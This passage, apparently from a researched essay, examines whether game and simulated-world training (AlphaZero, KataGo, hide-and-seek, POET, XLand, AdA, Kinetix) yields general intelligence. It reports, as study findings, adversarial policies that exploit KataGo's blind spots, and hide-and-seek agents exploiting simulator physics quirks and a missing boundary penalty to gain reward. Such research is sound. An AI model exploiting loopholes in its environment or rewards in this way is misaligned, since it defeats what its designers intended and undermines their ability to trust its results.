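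### What a fixed game can teach

AlphaZero gives more support to the claim that an agent learns only what its world contains. Its learning method worked in three games, but it produced a separate specialized network for each. *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained for chess or shogi cannot play Go well. The chess network can't take a Go board as input. Its input is an eight-by-eight board and its output covers 4,672 encoded moves, while the Go network's input is a 19-by-19 board and its output covers 362.

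A network can generalise much better between closely related games. KataGo handles many board sizes and sets of rules with a single network. Friday9i's forum post in *Game programs for boards more than 19x19* describes training it by self-play on large boards until it played well on 50 by 50, apart from occasional scoring errors. This is real generalisation, but the games all share the same basic rules for placing and capturing stones.

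AlphaZero also needed far more practice than humans do. Someone who played ten games of Go a day for 50 years would play about 180,000, and AlphaZero played more than a hundred times as many. By Chollet's definition, skill gained through so much practice shows little intelligence.

Once a network plays a game perfectly, it has nothing left to learn from it, as the loss function shows for tic-tac-toe. Perfect tic-tac-toe ends in a draw, so when both copies play perfectly, *z* is 0 in every game, *v* is 0 in every position they reach, and the forecast error is 0. The search also returns the probabilities that the network already gives, so **π** equals **p**. If two moves are equally good and each has a probability of 0.5, the cross-entropy is still 0.69, but that is its minimum for this target, so no change to the network can lower it. The only term that can still change the network penalizes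 large weights, which has nothing to do with the game. Random exploration still causes an occasional blunder, but a fully trained network already finds the best reply, so more games would not improve its play.

Go is nowhere near this point, and KataGo is still improving. The limit in Go is instead the scope of the training signal. Every further game can make the network a better Go player, but none rewards it for anything else.

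Samothrakis, Soemers and Machlanski (2024), in *Games of Knightian Uncertainty as AGI testbeds*, argue that success in games did not bring general intelligence because the agents adapted to particular games without becoming able to adapt to new situations. They propose games whose rules can change without warning, so that a rook might start moving like a bishop. In one version of their test, an agent trained on chess and its variants would have to learn poker or backgammon from five to ten demonstration games, with no simulator to search in. AlphaZero would need a redesign to take such a test, and its training did not reward that kind of flexibility.

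### Blind spots in KataGo

Self-play can also fail to teach everything that matters within a game. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an adversary solely to beat KataGo. It played against a frozen copy of KataGo, learned only from its own moves, and used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Their first adversary got KataGo to pass too early and lose on points. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, but a simple restriction on when KataGo could pass stopped it completely.

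With that restriction in place, Wang and colleagues trained another adversary, using about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. It gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo often predicts a win with over 99% confidence until just before the capture. The adversary won 97% of games against an undefended KataGo running 4,096 simulations per move, a setting at which KataGo plays well above the level of the best humans. Even when KataGo ran ten million simulations per move, which can take more than an hour, the adversary won 72% of 50 games.

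The adversary itself loses to human amateurs. A Go expert on the team learned the trick from its games and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The expert even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. In ordinary play, the bots have the advantage. Son, in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*, quotes Shin as saying that humans "simply cannot beat AI in an even game". The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that Shin won a three-game match 2–1 in July 2026, but with a two-stone head start.

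KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of self-play games from positions with such rings. This worked against the original adversary, which lost all 50 games against a May 2023 network that used only 32 simulations per move. But after further training, the adversary won 47% of games against the same network at 4,096 simulations per move.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence on later networks and tried two more. In one, they alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. New attackers beat all of them:

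| Defence | Simulations per move by the defender | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions, December 2023 network | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same defence, May 2024 network | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, last attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, new attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. *Beyond the Board* reports that the attacker's win rate against the December 2023 network fell to 27% at 65,536 simulations. The new attacker that won 81% of games against the nine-round defence won only 4% when the defender used 4,096 simulations. Tseng and colleagues also found an attack that doesn't use rings. In this attack, the December 2023 network needlessly gives away two stones, and the ban on repetition then stops it from recapturing. The attack won 91% of games at 512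 simulations.

Amateurs can easily learn to handle the ring positions, so the right moves are not hard to compute, and the intractability of Go doesn't explain these defeats. KataGo seems to have learned a way of judging whether stones are safe that works in normal games but fails on rings. Since the transformer failed too, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. In self-play, the opponent has the same habits, so it rarely creates the positions that would expose a shared mistake, even though the rules allow them. They haven't proved this, and they leave open whether a much deeper transformer would do better.

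The newest KataGo network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024. KataGo has since gained stronger networks, including a large one released in April 2026, and the attacks' earlier win rates may not apply to them. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a much wider range of attacks might still remove the weakness, but in their nine-round experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them.

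## Hide-and-seek and POET: worlds that get harder as the agents improve

Once an agent has mastered a fixed world, such as tic-tac-toe, more training there doesn't help. In 2019, two research groups tried to make simple worlds that would keep challenging agents as they improved. At OpenAI, agents played hide-and-seek in an arena full of movable objects, so each side's new strategy became a new problem for the other. At Uber AI Labs, a program called POET generated harder obstacle courses as its agents learned to cross the old ones.

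### Six strategies in hide-and-seek

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes games of hide-and-seek between one to three hiders and one to three seekers in a simulated arena 18 metres square. The arena contained randomly placed walls and rooms, three to nine boxes, and two ramps. Agents could move, grab nearby objects and lock them in place, and only the team that locked an object could unlock it.

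A game lasted 240 time steps. For the first 96, the seekers could not move and nobody earned any reward, which gave the hiders time to prepare. On each later step, the hiders received +1 if they were all out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite. An agent lost 10 points if it went too far outside the arena. No reward depended on using the boxes or ramps.

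The agents learned by self-play with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method. A policy network chose the actions, and a critic network predicted future reward. When an action led to more reward than the critic had predicted, PPO made that action more likely, while limiting how much the policy could change in one update. The policy received only what the agent could sense, but during training the critic received information about the whole arena. When Baker and colleagues restricted the critic to the agent's own view, the agents didn't get past the third of the strategies below with the same amount of computation.

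| Strategy | Games played when it appeared |
|---|---|
| Seekers chase, hiders run away | from the start |
| Hiders build forts by moving boxes together and locking them | about 25 million |
| Seekers drag a ramp to the fort and climb in | about 100 million |
| Hiders first take the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them there | about 110 million |
| Seekers ride to the fort on top of a box | about 380 million |
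| Hiders lock all the boxes before building the fort | later still |

Competition between hiders and seekers produced this curriculum without anyone designing it. Ramps become useful to seekers only after hiders build forts, and hiders gain nothing by locking the ramps until seekers start using them. Researchers call such a sequence of tasks an autocurriculum.

The ride on the box, which the team named "box surfing", depends on a quirk of the simulator. An agent moves by applying a force to itself, and the force works even when the agent isn't touching the ground. A seeker can therefore bring a box to a locked ramp, climb onto the box, grab it and push itself along with the box underneath. Quanta Magazine reports that the researchers had predicted the chasing and the forts but not box surfing. According to Packt Hub, some hiders also exploited the contact physics to remove ramps from the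 arena, and some seekers launched themselves into the air by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle. Before the researchers added a penalty for leaving the arena, a few hiders learned to take a box and run away with it endlessly.

Box surfing shows that an agent can find possibilities in a simulator that its designers didn't know about. But here the agent learned a fact about the simulator that would be false in a real room.

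Competition alone did not produce the six strategies. When Baker and colleagues removed the walls, teams of one to three agents reached only four strategies, and one-on-one games only two. They attribute this to the loss of randomness in the layouts. But removing the walls also left the agents with no walls to build against, and a simpler arena with a fixed room still produced four strategies. Either way, the result fits what *Neural MMO* argues, that competition is no substitute for a rich environment.

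### What the hiders could do elsewhere

Baker and colleagues then tested whether the skills transferred to five new tasks with the same kinds of objects and actions. They compared agents pretrained in hide-and-seek with agents trained from scratch and with agents pretrained by count-based exploration, which rewards an agent for reaching situations it has rarely visited. For four of the tasks, they replaced the last layer of the network and continued training. For the fifth, a counting task, they froze the network and trained only a classifier that took the network's memory as input.

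| Test | Task | Effect of pretraining in hide-and-seek |
|---|---|---|
| Object Counting | Watch six boxes disappear to the left or right behind a wall, and say how many went each way | Slightly worse than count-based exploration |
| Lock and Return | Find a box among six rooms, lock it and return to the starting point | Slightly better than both alternatives |
| Sequential Lock | Discover the order in which four boxes must be locked, using ramps to get between rooms | Slightly better than both alternatives |
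| Construction From Blueprint | Put a box on each of one to four marked sites | Slightly better than both alternatives |
| Shelter Construction | Build a shelter around a cylinder | Same final reward as training from scratch, but slightly slower learning |

The last result is the most damaging, because the hiders had been building shelters for hundreds of millions of games. Baker and colleagues also tested policies saved during each of the six phases. On Lock and Return, performance rose with every phase, and the last policy did 20% better than the first. On Object Counting, the first policy did far better than all the others, so later training had destroyed a useful ability. On the two building tasks, a policy saved before the agents used any tools did about as well as the later ones.

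OpenAI concluded that the agents had a latent skill for building but could not use it in another context without a lot more training. Baker and colleagues suspect that the network's skills are too entangled to reuse separately. Another explanation is that the game never rewarded reusable skills. *Grounding Artificial Intelligence in the Origins of Human Behavior* (Nisioti and Moulin-Frier, 2020) describes a growing consensus that intelligence is "only as general as its environment requires", and in hide-and-seek the agents needed forts only for hiding. Baker and colleagues hope that more varied worlds will produce more general skills. They don't expect a seventh strategy to emerge in hide-and-seek, because they consider its space of strategies "inherently bounded".

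### How POET builds obstacle courses

Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, argue that no amount of competition at a fixed task, such as Go, will produce an AI that can write poetry and invent mathematics. They think the environment must change too, and eventually the reward. POET demonstrates the idea on a small scale, using two-legged walkers in a two-dimensional world, each controlled by a small neural network. A walker earns points for moving forward and loses 100 if it falls. It solves a course by reaching the end with a score of at least 230.

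POET starts with level ground and an untrained walker, and then repeats four operations.

1. **Mutation.** When a walker scores at least 200 on its course, POET can make altered copies of the course. It might widen the gaps, raise the stumps or roughen the ground.
2. **Filtering.** POET tries each new course with the walker inherited from the parent course. It discards the course if the score is below 50 (too hard) or above 300 (too easy), and favours the most unusual of the rest. When there are more than 20 active courses, it retires the oldest.
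3. **Training.** Each walker practises on its own course.
4. **Transfer.** POET regularly tries the other walkers on each course. If one of them does better than the current walker, a copy takes over.

For training, POET uses evolution strategies, a method that estimates how to improve a network by testing random variations of it. If θ stands for the network's weights, the estimated direction of improvement is

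$$\frac{1}{n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n}E(\theta+\sigma\epsilon_i)\,\epsilon_i$$

Here each εᵢ is a random change to the weights, σ sets its size, and E is the score of the changed network. POET tests *n* = 512 variations at each step and moves the weights towards those that scored well.

One run shows why transfer matters. The walker on level ground had learned to shuffle forward without fully standing up, which worked well enough that further training didn't change it. At iteration 400, POET created a course with small stumps and put a copy of this walker on it. The copy kept stumbling until it learned to stand up and jump. At iteration 1,175, POET transferred it back to the level ground, where it eventually scored 349. The original walker trained on level ground for 3,000 iterations without transfer and reached only 309.

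### Courses that direct training could not solve

Wang and colleagues took five difficult courses that POET had solved and trained new walkers directly on each, using the same learning method. The best scores from five attempts per course ranged from 13.6 to 39.6, far below the 230 required to solve a course. The walkers typically moved forward and then stopped in front of an obstacle, because standing still avoided the penalty for falling.

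They also tried a conventional curriculum that began with level ground and gradually added obstacles until it matched the target course. This often worked for the easiest of three difficulty levels, but not for the two harder ones. When they ran POET without transfer, it solved no course at the hardest level.

These comparisons support the value of detours, because POET's broad search solved some courses that a narrower search did not. But they favour POET in two ways. Wang and colleagues chose the targets from courses that POET had already solved, and POET can't be relied on to solve a course chosen in advance. They also gave the conventional curriculum only as much training as POET had used along the target's line of ancestors, which leaves out much of the training POET used on other branches.

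The number of iterations POET needed rose quickly with the difficulty of the course. Wang and colleagues defined difficulty by how many of three conditions a course met: high stumps, wide gaps and rough ground. POET needed 638 iterations on average to solve a course that met one condition, 1,180 for two and 2,178 for all three, so each extra condition multiplied the number by about 1.85. Steady multiplication like this would support the intractability objection, but three averages with wide error margins can't establish a law, and the difficulty levels are arbitrary.

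### Measuring whether anything new is happening

The original POET described a course by a few numbers, such as the height of its stumps, so it could produce only a few kinds of obstacle. *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) instead generates the ground with a small neural network that takes a horizontal position and returns the height of the ground there. Mutations can add parts to the network, so in principle it can produce any landscape.

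This meant that POET could no longer measure novelty by comparing stump heights, so Wang and colleagues compared how the walkers rank on each course instead. Suppose that walkers A, B and C finish in that order on level ground, and that C walks with one leg raised. That gait wastes energy on level ground, but it might put C first on a course with high stumps, with B second and A last. POET converts the ranks to numbers between −0.5 and 0.5, so the first course becomes (0.5, 0, −0.5) and the second (−0.5, 0, 0.5). The distance between them is √2 (about 1.41). A bumpier course where the walkers also rank A, B, C has a distance of 0 from level ground, however different it looks. A course counts as novel if it is far, on average, from its five nearest neighbours.

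Wang and colleagues measured progress over a run by counting the new courses that POET eventually solved. A course counted only if it was neither too easy nor too hard for every walker produced so far. The count levelled off after about 20,000 iterations in the original version. In the enhanced version it was still rising when the experiment ended at 60,000, though more slowly after 30,000 because harder courses took longer to learn. A run took about 12 days on 750 processor cores. Direct training again failed on most of the later courses, this time with PPO as well as evolution strategies.

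Even so, Wang and colleagues expect the count to flatten eventually, because a two-legged walker can physically cross only so many landscapes. The count also doesn't measure generality. POET's walkers tended to specialize in their own kinds of terrain, so the range of skills grew across the population rather than in any single agent. XLand, a later DeepMind project, trained one agent across a large space of generated games.

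### Does generality require new worlds?

Jiang, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette (2022), in *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration*, argue that an agent can keep becoming more general only if it keeps exploring new environments. They call agent A more general than agent B on a set of tasks if A performs acceptably on more of the tasks than B does, and does at least as well as B on every task where B performs acceptably. An "increasingly general intelligence" is a system that keeps becoming more general in this sense.

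Jiang and colleagues argue that an agent learns nothing more from an environment it has mastered, and little from one that is far too hard. Exploring inside a simulator changes which experiences the agent has, but it can't produce an experience that the simulator doesn't contain. Adjustable settings only delay the point at which the agent runs out of things to learn. They conclude that the agent must also search the space of environments.

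Simply collecting more data isn't enough, because the agent's habits determine which data it collects. In their example, a shopping assistant finds good deals on Amazon, visits it more often, gets better at using it and eventually never looks anywhere else. They therefore propose to choose each new environment *m* by maximizing

$$C(m,\pi)+\alpha_D\sum_i\Delta_D(m,m_i)-\sum_k\alpha_k\,\Delta_G(m,m_k)$$

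*C* is how much the current policy π could learn from *m*. The next term rewards distance from environments *mᵢ* already found, to keep the choices diverse. The last penalises distance from examples *mₖ* of tasks that people care about, and the α's are weights. Without the last term, the search would run over all possible programs, and Jiang and colleagues say it might take an astronomical number of attempts to find even one that works as an environment. They propose to solve this form of intractability by starting from human examples, which means giving up the idea of a world made without human knowledge.

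The argument is convincing about endless improvement but weaker about reaching any particular level of generality, since an agent might learn enough from a large, fixed world to handle tasks outside it. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that models trained on fixed collections of text already show impressive generality. They also assume that the agent remembers its old solutions, which the hide-and-seek agents failed to do with counting.

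### Open-endedness

Researchers call a process that keeps producing new and interesting things open-ended, with biological evolution as the usual model. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, made the idea precise by bringing in an observer. The system produces a series of artifacts, such as designs, policies or obstacle courses, and the observer tries to predict them. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting artifact T after seeing the first t. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

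$$\text{Novelty:}\quad \forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\ \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')]>\mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

$$\text{Learnability:}\quad \forall T,\ \forall t<t'<T:\ \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)]<\mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

Novelty means that, whatever the observer has seen, something harder to predict is always to come. Learnability means that seeing more of the past always makes a given future artifact easier to predict. A television showing random static fails the novelty condition, because the observer soon learns the overall pattern of the noise and later static is no harder to predict. Constantly switching between unrelated channels provides novelty but fails the learnability condition, because the earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next one.

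By this definition, AlphaGo was open-ended for human players, who found its successive strategies surprising and could learn from them, even though it could only play Go. Hughes and colleagues therefore claim that a superhuman general intelligence must be open-ended, but not that every open-ended system is general. They add that a system may stop being open-ended. They expect POET to plateau once its walkers can cross every possible terrain, and they note that novelty in the XLand agent's behaviour began to flatten after about a month of training.

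In *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, Zhu and Van Roy (2026) object that a system can produce novel and learnable policies forever without getting better at anything. They propose measuring how much information about the environment an agent needs to earn a given reward, and call an environment open-ended if some agent can keep increasing this amount at a steady rate. They study bandits, simple environments where the agent repeatedly picks an option and receives a reward. With eight options, three bits are enough to identify the best one, so learning must end.

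They also construct a bandit problem in which learning need not end. The agent faces an infinite row of switches, each with a hidden value drawn from a normal distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation 1. On each step it turns on any finite set of switches and receives the sum of their values, plus some noise. About 16% of the switches have positive values, so there is always another good one to find. The rules fit in a few sentences, but the random values supply endless new information. However, everything the agent learns is about which switches to turn on. An agent can therefore keep learning useful things forever in a simple world without moving towards general intelligence.

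### Why the worlds run out, and who chooses the next one

In practice, these systems stall because the generator may run out of different worlds, as in the original POET, or the agent's body or network may be too limited for the next challenge. Harder worlds also take longer to learn. *TerraLingua* (2026) adds that traditional artificial-life simulations have too little meaningful structure for achievements to build on one another. *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (2026) proposes that the system eventually revise the procedure that changes its agents and worlds, which people still set in POET.

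Choosing badly among the available worlds can stall training too. POET judges a course by the walker's score, but agents can make progress that a score doesn't show. *Open-Ended Multi-Agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-Modal LLMs* (Pantè, Fanti and Capobianco, 2026) gives an example from small battles in StarCraft II. A team of agents won the early fighting and outnumbered the last enemy, but then played badly and lost. Its win rate was 0%, although it was close to a winning strategy.

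Their method, Visual Inspection of Policies (VIP), gives a recording of the latest battle, the win rate and a list of earlier tasks to a model that can interpret video and produce text. The model then recommends what to train on next. In the example, it recommended staying with the same battle, and the win rate rose to about 80%.

Pantè and colleagues trained agents on sequences chosen from 12 maps, then gave them further practice on three held-out maps before measuring their win rates:

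| Choice of training tasks | 10 marines against 11 | 3 Stalkers against 4 Zealots | 3 Stalkers and 5 Zealots on each side |
|---|---|---|---|
| VIP | 53% | 84% | 76% |
| Same model without video | 51% | 0% | 21% |
| Random | 49% | 0% | 59% |
| No earlier training | 40% | 4% | 16% |

The video made a large difference on two maps and almost none on the third, the marines map. Two methods that chose tasks by numerical estimates of learning potential won at most 4% of battles on any map. Tuning the training settings separately for each map beat VIP on two maps, but took about 100 times as many steps per map as VIP's entire curriculum.

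VIP improves the choice of worlds, but only from a fixed list of existing maps. An earlier system, OMNI-EPIC, has a language model write new environments as code, though Pantè and colleagues point out that this works only in simulators that accept such code. In both systems the agent learns from simulated experience, but a model trained on human data selects what is worth learning. Their successes are therefore weaker evidence than POET's for what an artificial world can produce without human knowledge.

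## XLand: one agent trained across generated games

POET produced many specialised walkers. In 2021, DeepMind instead tried to give a single agent a wide range of skills by training it on hundreds of thousands of games in a simulated 3D world called XLand. The games are built from simple elements that a program can combine in an enormous number of ways, so XLand directly tests whether more variety in simple worlds produces more general agents.

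### How XLand builds a task

*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes tasks that each combine a world, a game and a set of other players. A program lays out the world as a grid of tiles, with floors at different heights and ramps between them. It then adds objects in four shapes (cube, sphere, pyramid and slab) and three colours (black, purple and yellow). Up to three players share the world. Each has a gadget that either freezes an object for five seconds or removes an object or player for three seconds.

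The game gives every player a goal built from a few relations: being near something, on it, holding it or seeing it, and the opposites of these. One example goal is to hold a purple sphere while near a yellow sphere, or else to be near a yellow sphere while seeing an opponent who isn't holding it. In symbols, this is

$$(A\wedge B)\vee(B\wedge C\wedge D)$$

where ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or". *A* is true if the agent holds the purple sphere, *B* if it is near the yellow sphere, *C* if it sees the opponent, and *D* if the opponent isn't holding the yellow sphere. The agent earns 1 on every time step when the whole formula is true, and 0 otherwise. Part of a game might go like this:

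| Situation | A | B | C | D | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent picks up the purple sphere in an empty corner | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| It carries the purple sphere to the yellow one | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The opponent appears and snatches the purple sphere | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The opponent drops it and picks up the yellow sphere beside the agent | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The agent can now earn reward again by picking up the purple sphere. A game lasts 900 steps, or two minutes, so no score can exceed 900. The agent receives its own goal as input, but not the other players' goals or its reward. It has to judge from the pixels it sees whether it has succeeded.

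Hide-and-seek is one game in this space. Stooke and colleagues calculate that goals with up to three alternatives, each combining three relations, allow more than 10³⁷ two-player games. A nine-by-nine grid allows more than 10¹⁶ terrains. These numbers overstate the variety, because swapping yellow and purple throughout a game creates a different game that teaches an agent almost nothing new.

### Choosing tasks the agent can learn from

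According to DeepMind figures given in TechTalks' *Is DeepMind's new reinforcement learning system a step toward general AI?*, each agent trained on about 700,000 games, 4,000 worlds and 3.4 million distinct tasks. Training took 200 billion steps, which would last about 845 years at the game's normal speed.

Like POET, the training program discards tasks that are too easy or too hard. It first has the agent play each task ten times and compares the scores with those of a policy that acts at random. It accepts the task only if the agent rarely scores high but reliably beats the random policy, and the random policy does badly. For example, the thresholds might require that the agent never score above 450, that it beat the random policy by more than 2 points every time, and that the random policy average less than 5.

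The best thresholds change as the agent improves. Stooke and colleagues trained a population of agents side by side, each with its own thresholds. When one agent clearly outperformed another, they replaced the weaker agent with a copy of the stronger one and slightly altered the copy's thresholds. They trained five generations this way, and each new generation began by imitating the best agent of the previous one. In the first two generations, an agent that reached its goal then earned reward for undoing it, which encouraged it to keep changing things in its world.

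The variety of games alone was not enough to train the agent well. In one experiment, removing the selection of tasks cut the score on the agent's weaker games by about 65%. Without either task selection or the reward for undoing goals, agents starting from scratch learned nothing useful. These results support the part of the optimists' claim about better learning algorithms, since the same enormous space of games was available in every case.

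### Results on new games

The main test used 1,678 combinations of world and game that the agent had not seen before, each with seven different co-players, for 11,746 tasks. The final agent earned some reward on 95% of them. Stooke and colleagues examined the rest and found that they were impossible even for a human. Some required the agent to make an uncooperative opponent hold an object.

A single rewarded step out of 900 counts as success on this measure, so it shows only that the agent rarely failed completely. A stricter measure divides the agent's score by the best score that a collection of trained agents could achieve. The agent's median on this measure was 112%, and it reached at least 82% on nine-tenths of the games. Because other agents set the standard, this measure doesn't show how close the agent came to perfect play.

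The researchers also designed 42 tasks by hand, including some that training could never have produced. In one, the agent had to reach a pyramid on a high floor with no ramp. It threw objects around until a slab landed against the upper floor, froze the slab in place and walked up it. According to TechTalks, DeepMind's researchers wrote on their blog that such behaviours "often appear to be accidental", although they occurred consistently.

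The agent failed when a task required several ramps. It also failed when a chasm separated it from its target, because it fell in and could not get out. None of its training worlds had a place it couldn't escape. In another task, a player followed the agent, and the agent had to lead that player onto a particular floor. It never discovered how because it never experimented with the other player's behaviour.

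Thirty minutes of further training, or 100 million steps, fixed that last failure. Across a selection of the hand-designed tasks, the agent averaged 39% of the maximum reward before this training and 77% after it. An agent trained from scratch for 100 million steps averaged about 9%. Pretraining in hide-and-seek had given much smaller benefits, so this result is evidence that varied games produce more reusable skills. The comparison is rough because the experiments also differed in their networks, amounts of training and test tasks.

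### AdA: learning within a few trials

If the 2021 agent couldn't play a new game at first sight, it needed more training. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Bauer, Baumli and colleagues, 2023) describes a successor, AdA (Adaptive Agent), which can learn a new game by trial and error without changes to its network's weights.

For AdA, DeepMind added rules that let objects turn into other objects. When a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, for instance, both might vanish and leave other objects in their place. The game can hide these rules from the player. In one test task, the player must hold a black cube, but the world starts without one. Bringing the right pair of objects together creates the cube, while combining another pair destroys the objects needed to make it. AdA tries different combinations in its first one or two attempts. Once it has found the right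 pair, it goes directly to those objects and gradually shortens its route.

AdA acquired this ability by playing each training task between one and six times in a row. The world resets after every attempt, or trial, but AdA's memory carries over until the task changes. AdA can therefore use what it discovers in an early trial to earn reward in a later one, and training reinforces this behavior. In this process, called meta-reinforcement learning, slow changes to the weights produce a fast learning procedure that runs in the agent's memory.

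The memory is a Transformer, the type of network behind most language models. It stores earlier internal activity, and the agent can use any part of it when choosing an action. The standard version covers about 1,800 steps, enough for six of the longest trials. A recurrent network of the same total size, which compresses the past into a single running summary, could not adapt in these worlds.

Extra trials improved AdA's score on more than 80% of 1,000 generated test tasks. It kept improving up to 13 trials, although it had never had more than six in training. But it showed no sign of giving up early reward to gather information for later, since it scored the same on its first trial whether it had one trial or eight.

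To compare AdA with people, Bauer and colleagues recruited 100 players and gave them 30 hand-designed tasks, after 23 practice tasks that taught them the controls and the kinds of rules. On most tasks, AdA improved with extra trials at least as fast as the players did. The players reported lag, which may have lowered their scores, so the experiment is better evidence of how fast each improved than of who played better. People could solve a few tasks that AdA could not. In one, lifting or touching two objects destroyed them, and the player had to push them together with a third object. AdA did better on a task that required very careful handling.

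"Human timescale" describes only AdA's adaptation after training. The training itself took 100 billion steps and about five weeks on 64 of Google's AI chips, including a week to train a smaller teacher. Under Chollet's definition, this much experience would count heavily against AdA. But AdA shows that training in artificial worlds can produce a way of learning, not just a finished policy as AlphaZero's training did.

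### What happens when the agent or the worlds grow

Bauer and colleagues varied the size of AdA's Transformer, the length of its memory, and the number and complexity of its tasks. They measured size in parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network.

| What they varied | Range | Effect on held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | 6 million to 265 million parameters | Larger models scored higher after the same number of steps, but with equal total computation the best size was about 57 million |
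| Memory | 600 to 4,200 steps | Longer memories scored higher, even with equal computation |
| Number of tasks | 200 million or 25 billion | The larger pool gave higher scores, and helped a 75-million-parameter model more than a 23-million one |
| Complexity of terrain | One empty room or 4,000 terrains | In the empty room, performance fell beyond 42 million parameters; with many terrains, it rose up to at least 75 million |

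Each task that passed the selection took at least 2,250 steps of training, so an agent could practise on at most 11 million tasks in the 25 billion steps of this experiment, too few to exhaust either pool of tasks. The larger pool must have helped because it drew on 50,000 worlds and 500,000 games instead of 4,000 worlds and 50,000 games, which made the sample more varied.

The experiment on complexity is the most relevant to the claim that a simple world limits its agents. Both versions had the same 50,000 games, and the empty room had 5,000 starting arrangements of objects to make up for its single terrain. Even so, making the network bigger stopped helping sooner in the empty room. However, the two sets of agents began by imitating different teachers, and each set was tested in its own kind of world. The evidence for a decline in the empty room also comes from a single larger model, with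 57 million parameters. The result suggests that a simple world limits its agents, but it doesn't establish how much complexity an agent needs.

The curve for model size has a bearing on intractability. If *s* is the score, as a fraction of what AdA achieved after extra training on the test tasks, and *N* is the number of parameters, the results roughly fit

$$1-s=cN^{-a}$$

with *c* and *a* constant. On such a curve, halving the remaining shortfall always requires multiplying *N* by the same factor. If *a* were 0.5, for example, it would take four times as many parameters. This is polynomial growth, which is expensive but not intractable in the strict sense.

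The evidence for this curve is thin. Bauer and colleagues describe their models as spanning three orders of magnitude, but the largest, with 265 million parameters, is only 44 times the size of the smallest, with 6 million. The tasks also stayed equally difficult as the models grew, so the experiment did not measure how much more computation harder tasks require, which is what the intractability objection is about.

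Larger models were also harder to train. When the 265-million-parameter model learned from scratch, it did much worse than one with 23 million parameters. It overtook the smaller model only when it spent its first four billion steps imitating a trained agent.

### Kinetix: many bodies and one goal

Matthews, Beukman and colleagues at the University of Oxford (2024) took a similar approach in *Kinetix*, generating tens of millions of two-dimensional physics problems from circles, polygons, joints and thrusters. The agent controls every motor and thruster in a scene, so its body may be a walker in one task and a grasping arm or a spacecraft in the next. The goal is always to make a green shape touch a blue one without touching anything red.

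Many random scenes are trivial or have no solution. The generator discards those that solve themselves if the agent does nothing, but Matthews and colleagues consider it largely intractable to identify all the unsolvable ones. They therefore choose scenes by a measure called learnability,

$$p(1-p)$$

where *p* is the agent's current success rate. A scene that the agent solves half the time scores 0.25, one that it solves a tenth of the time scores 0.09, and one that it always or never solves scores 0. This removes every impossible scene. It also removes any solvable scene that the agent has not yet managed even once, which may include some of those it most needs.

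Matthews and colleagues tested the agent on 74 hand-designed scenes it had not seen in training, including pinball, a lunar lander and several walking robots. After five billion steps of training on scenes of the matching size, the agent solved most of the small scenes and some of the medium ones at the first attempt. On the large scenes, it improved very slowly and sometimes got worse. They suggest that random scenes with more parts are more often unsolvable, which leaves the agent fewer useful scenes to learn from.

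This confirms the main XLand result with other physics, other bodies and another learning algorithm. Training the agent further on a difficult scene also took far fewer attempts than starting from scratch, and the agent learned to solve some scenes that agents trained only on those scenes could not. DeepMind's AdA had benefited greatly from repeated training on the tasks where its predictions of reward were worst, but in early experiments on Kinetix a related method did no better than choosing scenes at random.

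The large scenes suggest a problem with trying to reach general intelligence by making random worlds more complex. If the useful share of worlds keeps shrinking, a program must generate and test more and more of them to find each good one. A better generator could avoid some of this computation, and the Kinetix results don't show how fast the computation would grow.

### Generality inside one designer's space

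TechTalks concluded that XLand shows generalisation to various tasks "in the same environment", and this objection also applies to the later experiments. AdA's generated test tasks came from the same distribution as its training tasks, with the same shapes, colours and relations. The hand-designed Kinetix scenes are new to the agent, but the random generator could have produced any of them.

The agents also tend to fail where their training had gaps. The XLand agent fell into a chasm because its worlds had never contained a trap. AdA could not use one object to push others, which XLand tasks extremely rarely require. When Bauer and colleagues showed AdA how a human expert solved some tasks, it sometimes copied the solution with great success, but the demonstrations could not make up for what was missing from its training. The improvised ramp is an exception, although the agent already knew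 how to throw objects, freeze them and walk up slopes.

Sathyanaraya Raghavachary, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, made a harsher criticism to TechTalks, calling XLand "more of the same". He argued that agents which understood the high-level structure of their tasks would not need 200 billion steps of training. This argument is weaker, because an ability can take a lot of training to acquire and still be genuine. AdA also needed an enormous amount of training, but it could then work out hidden rules within minutes.

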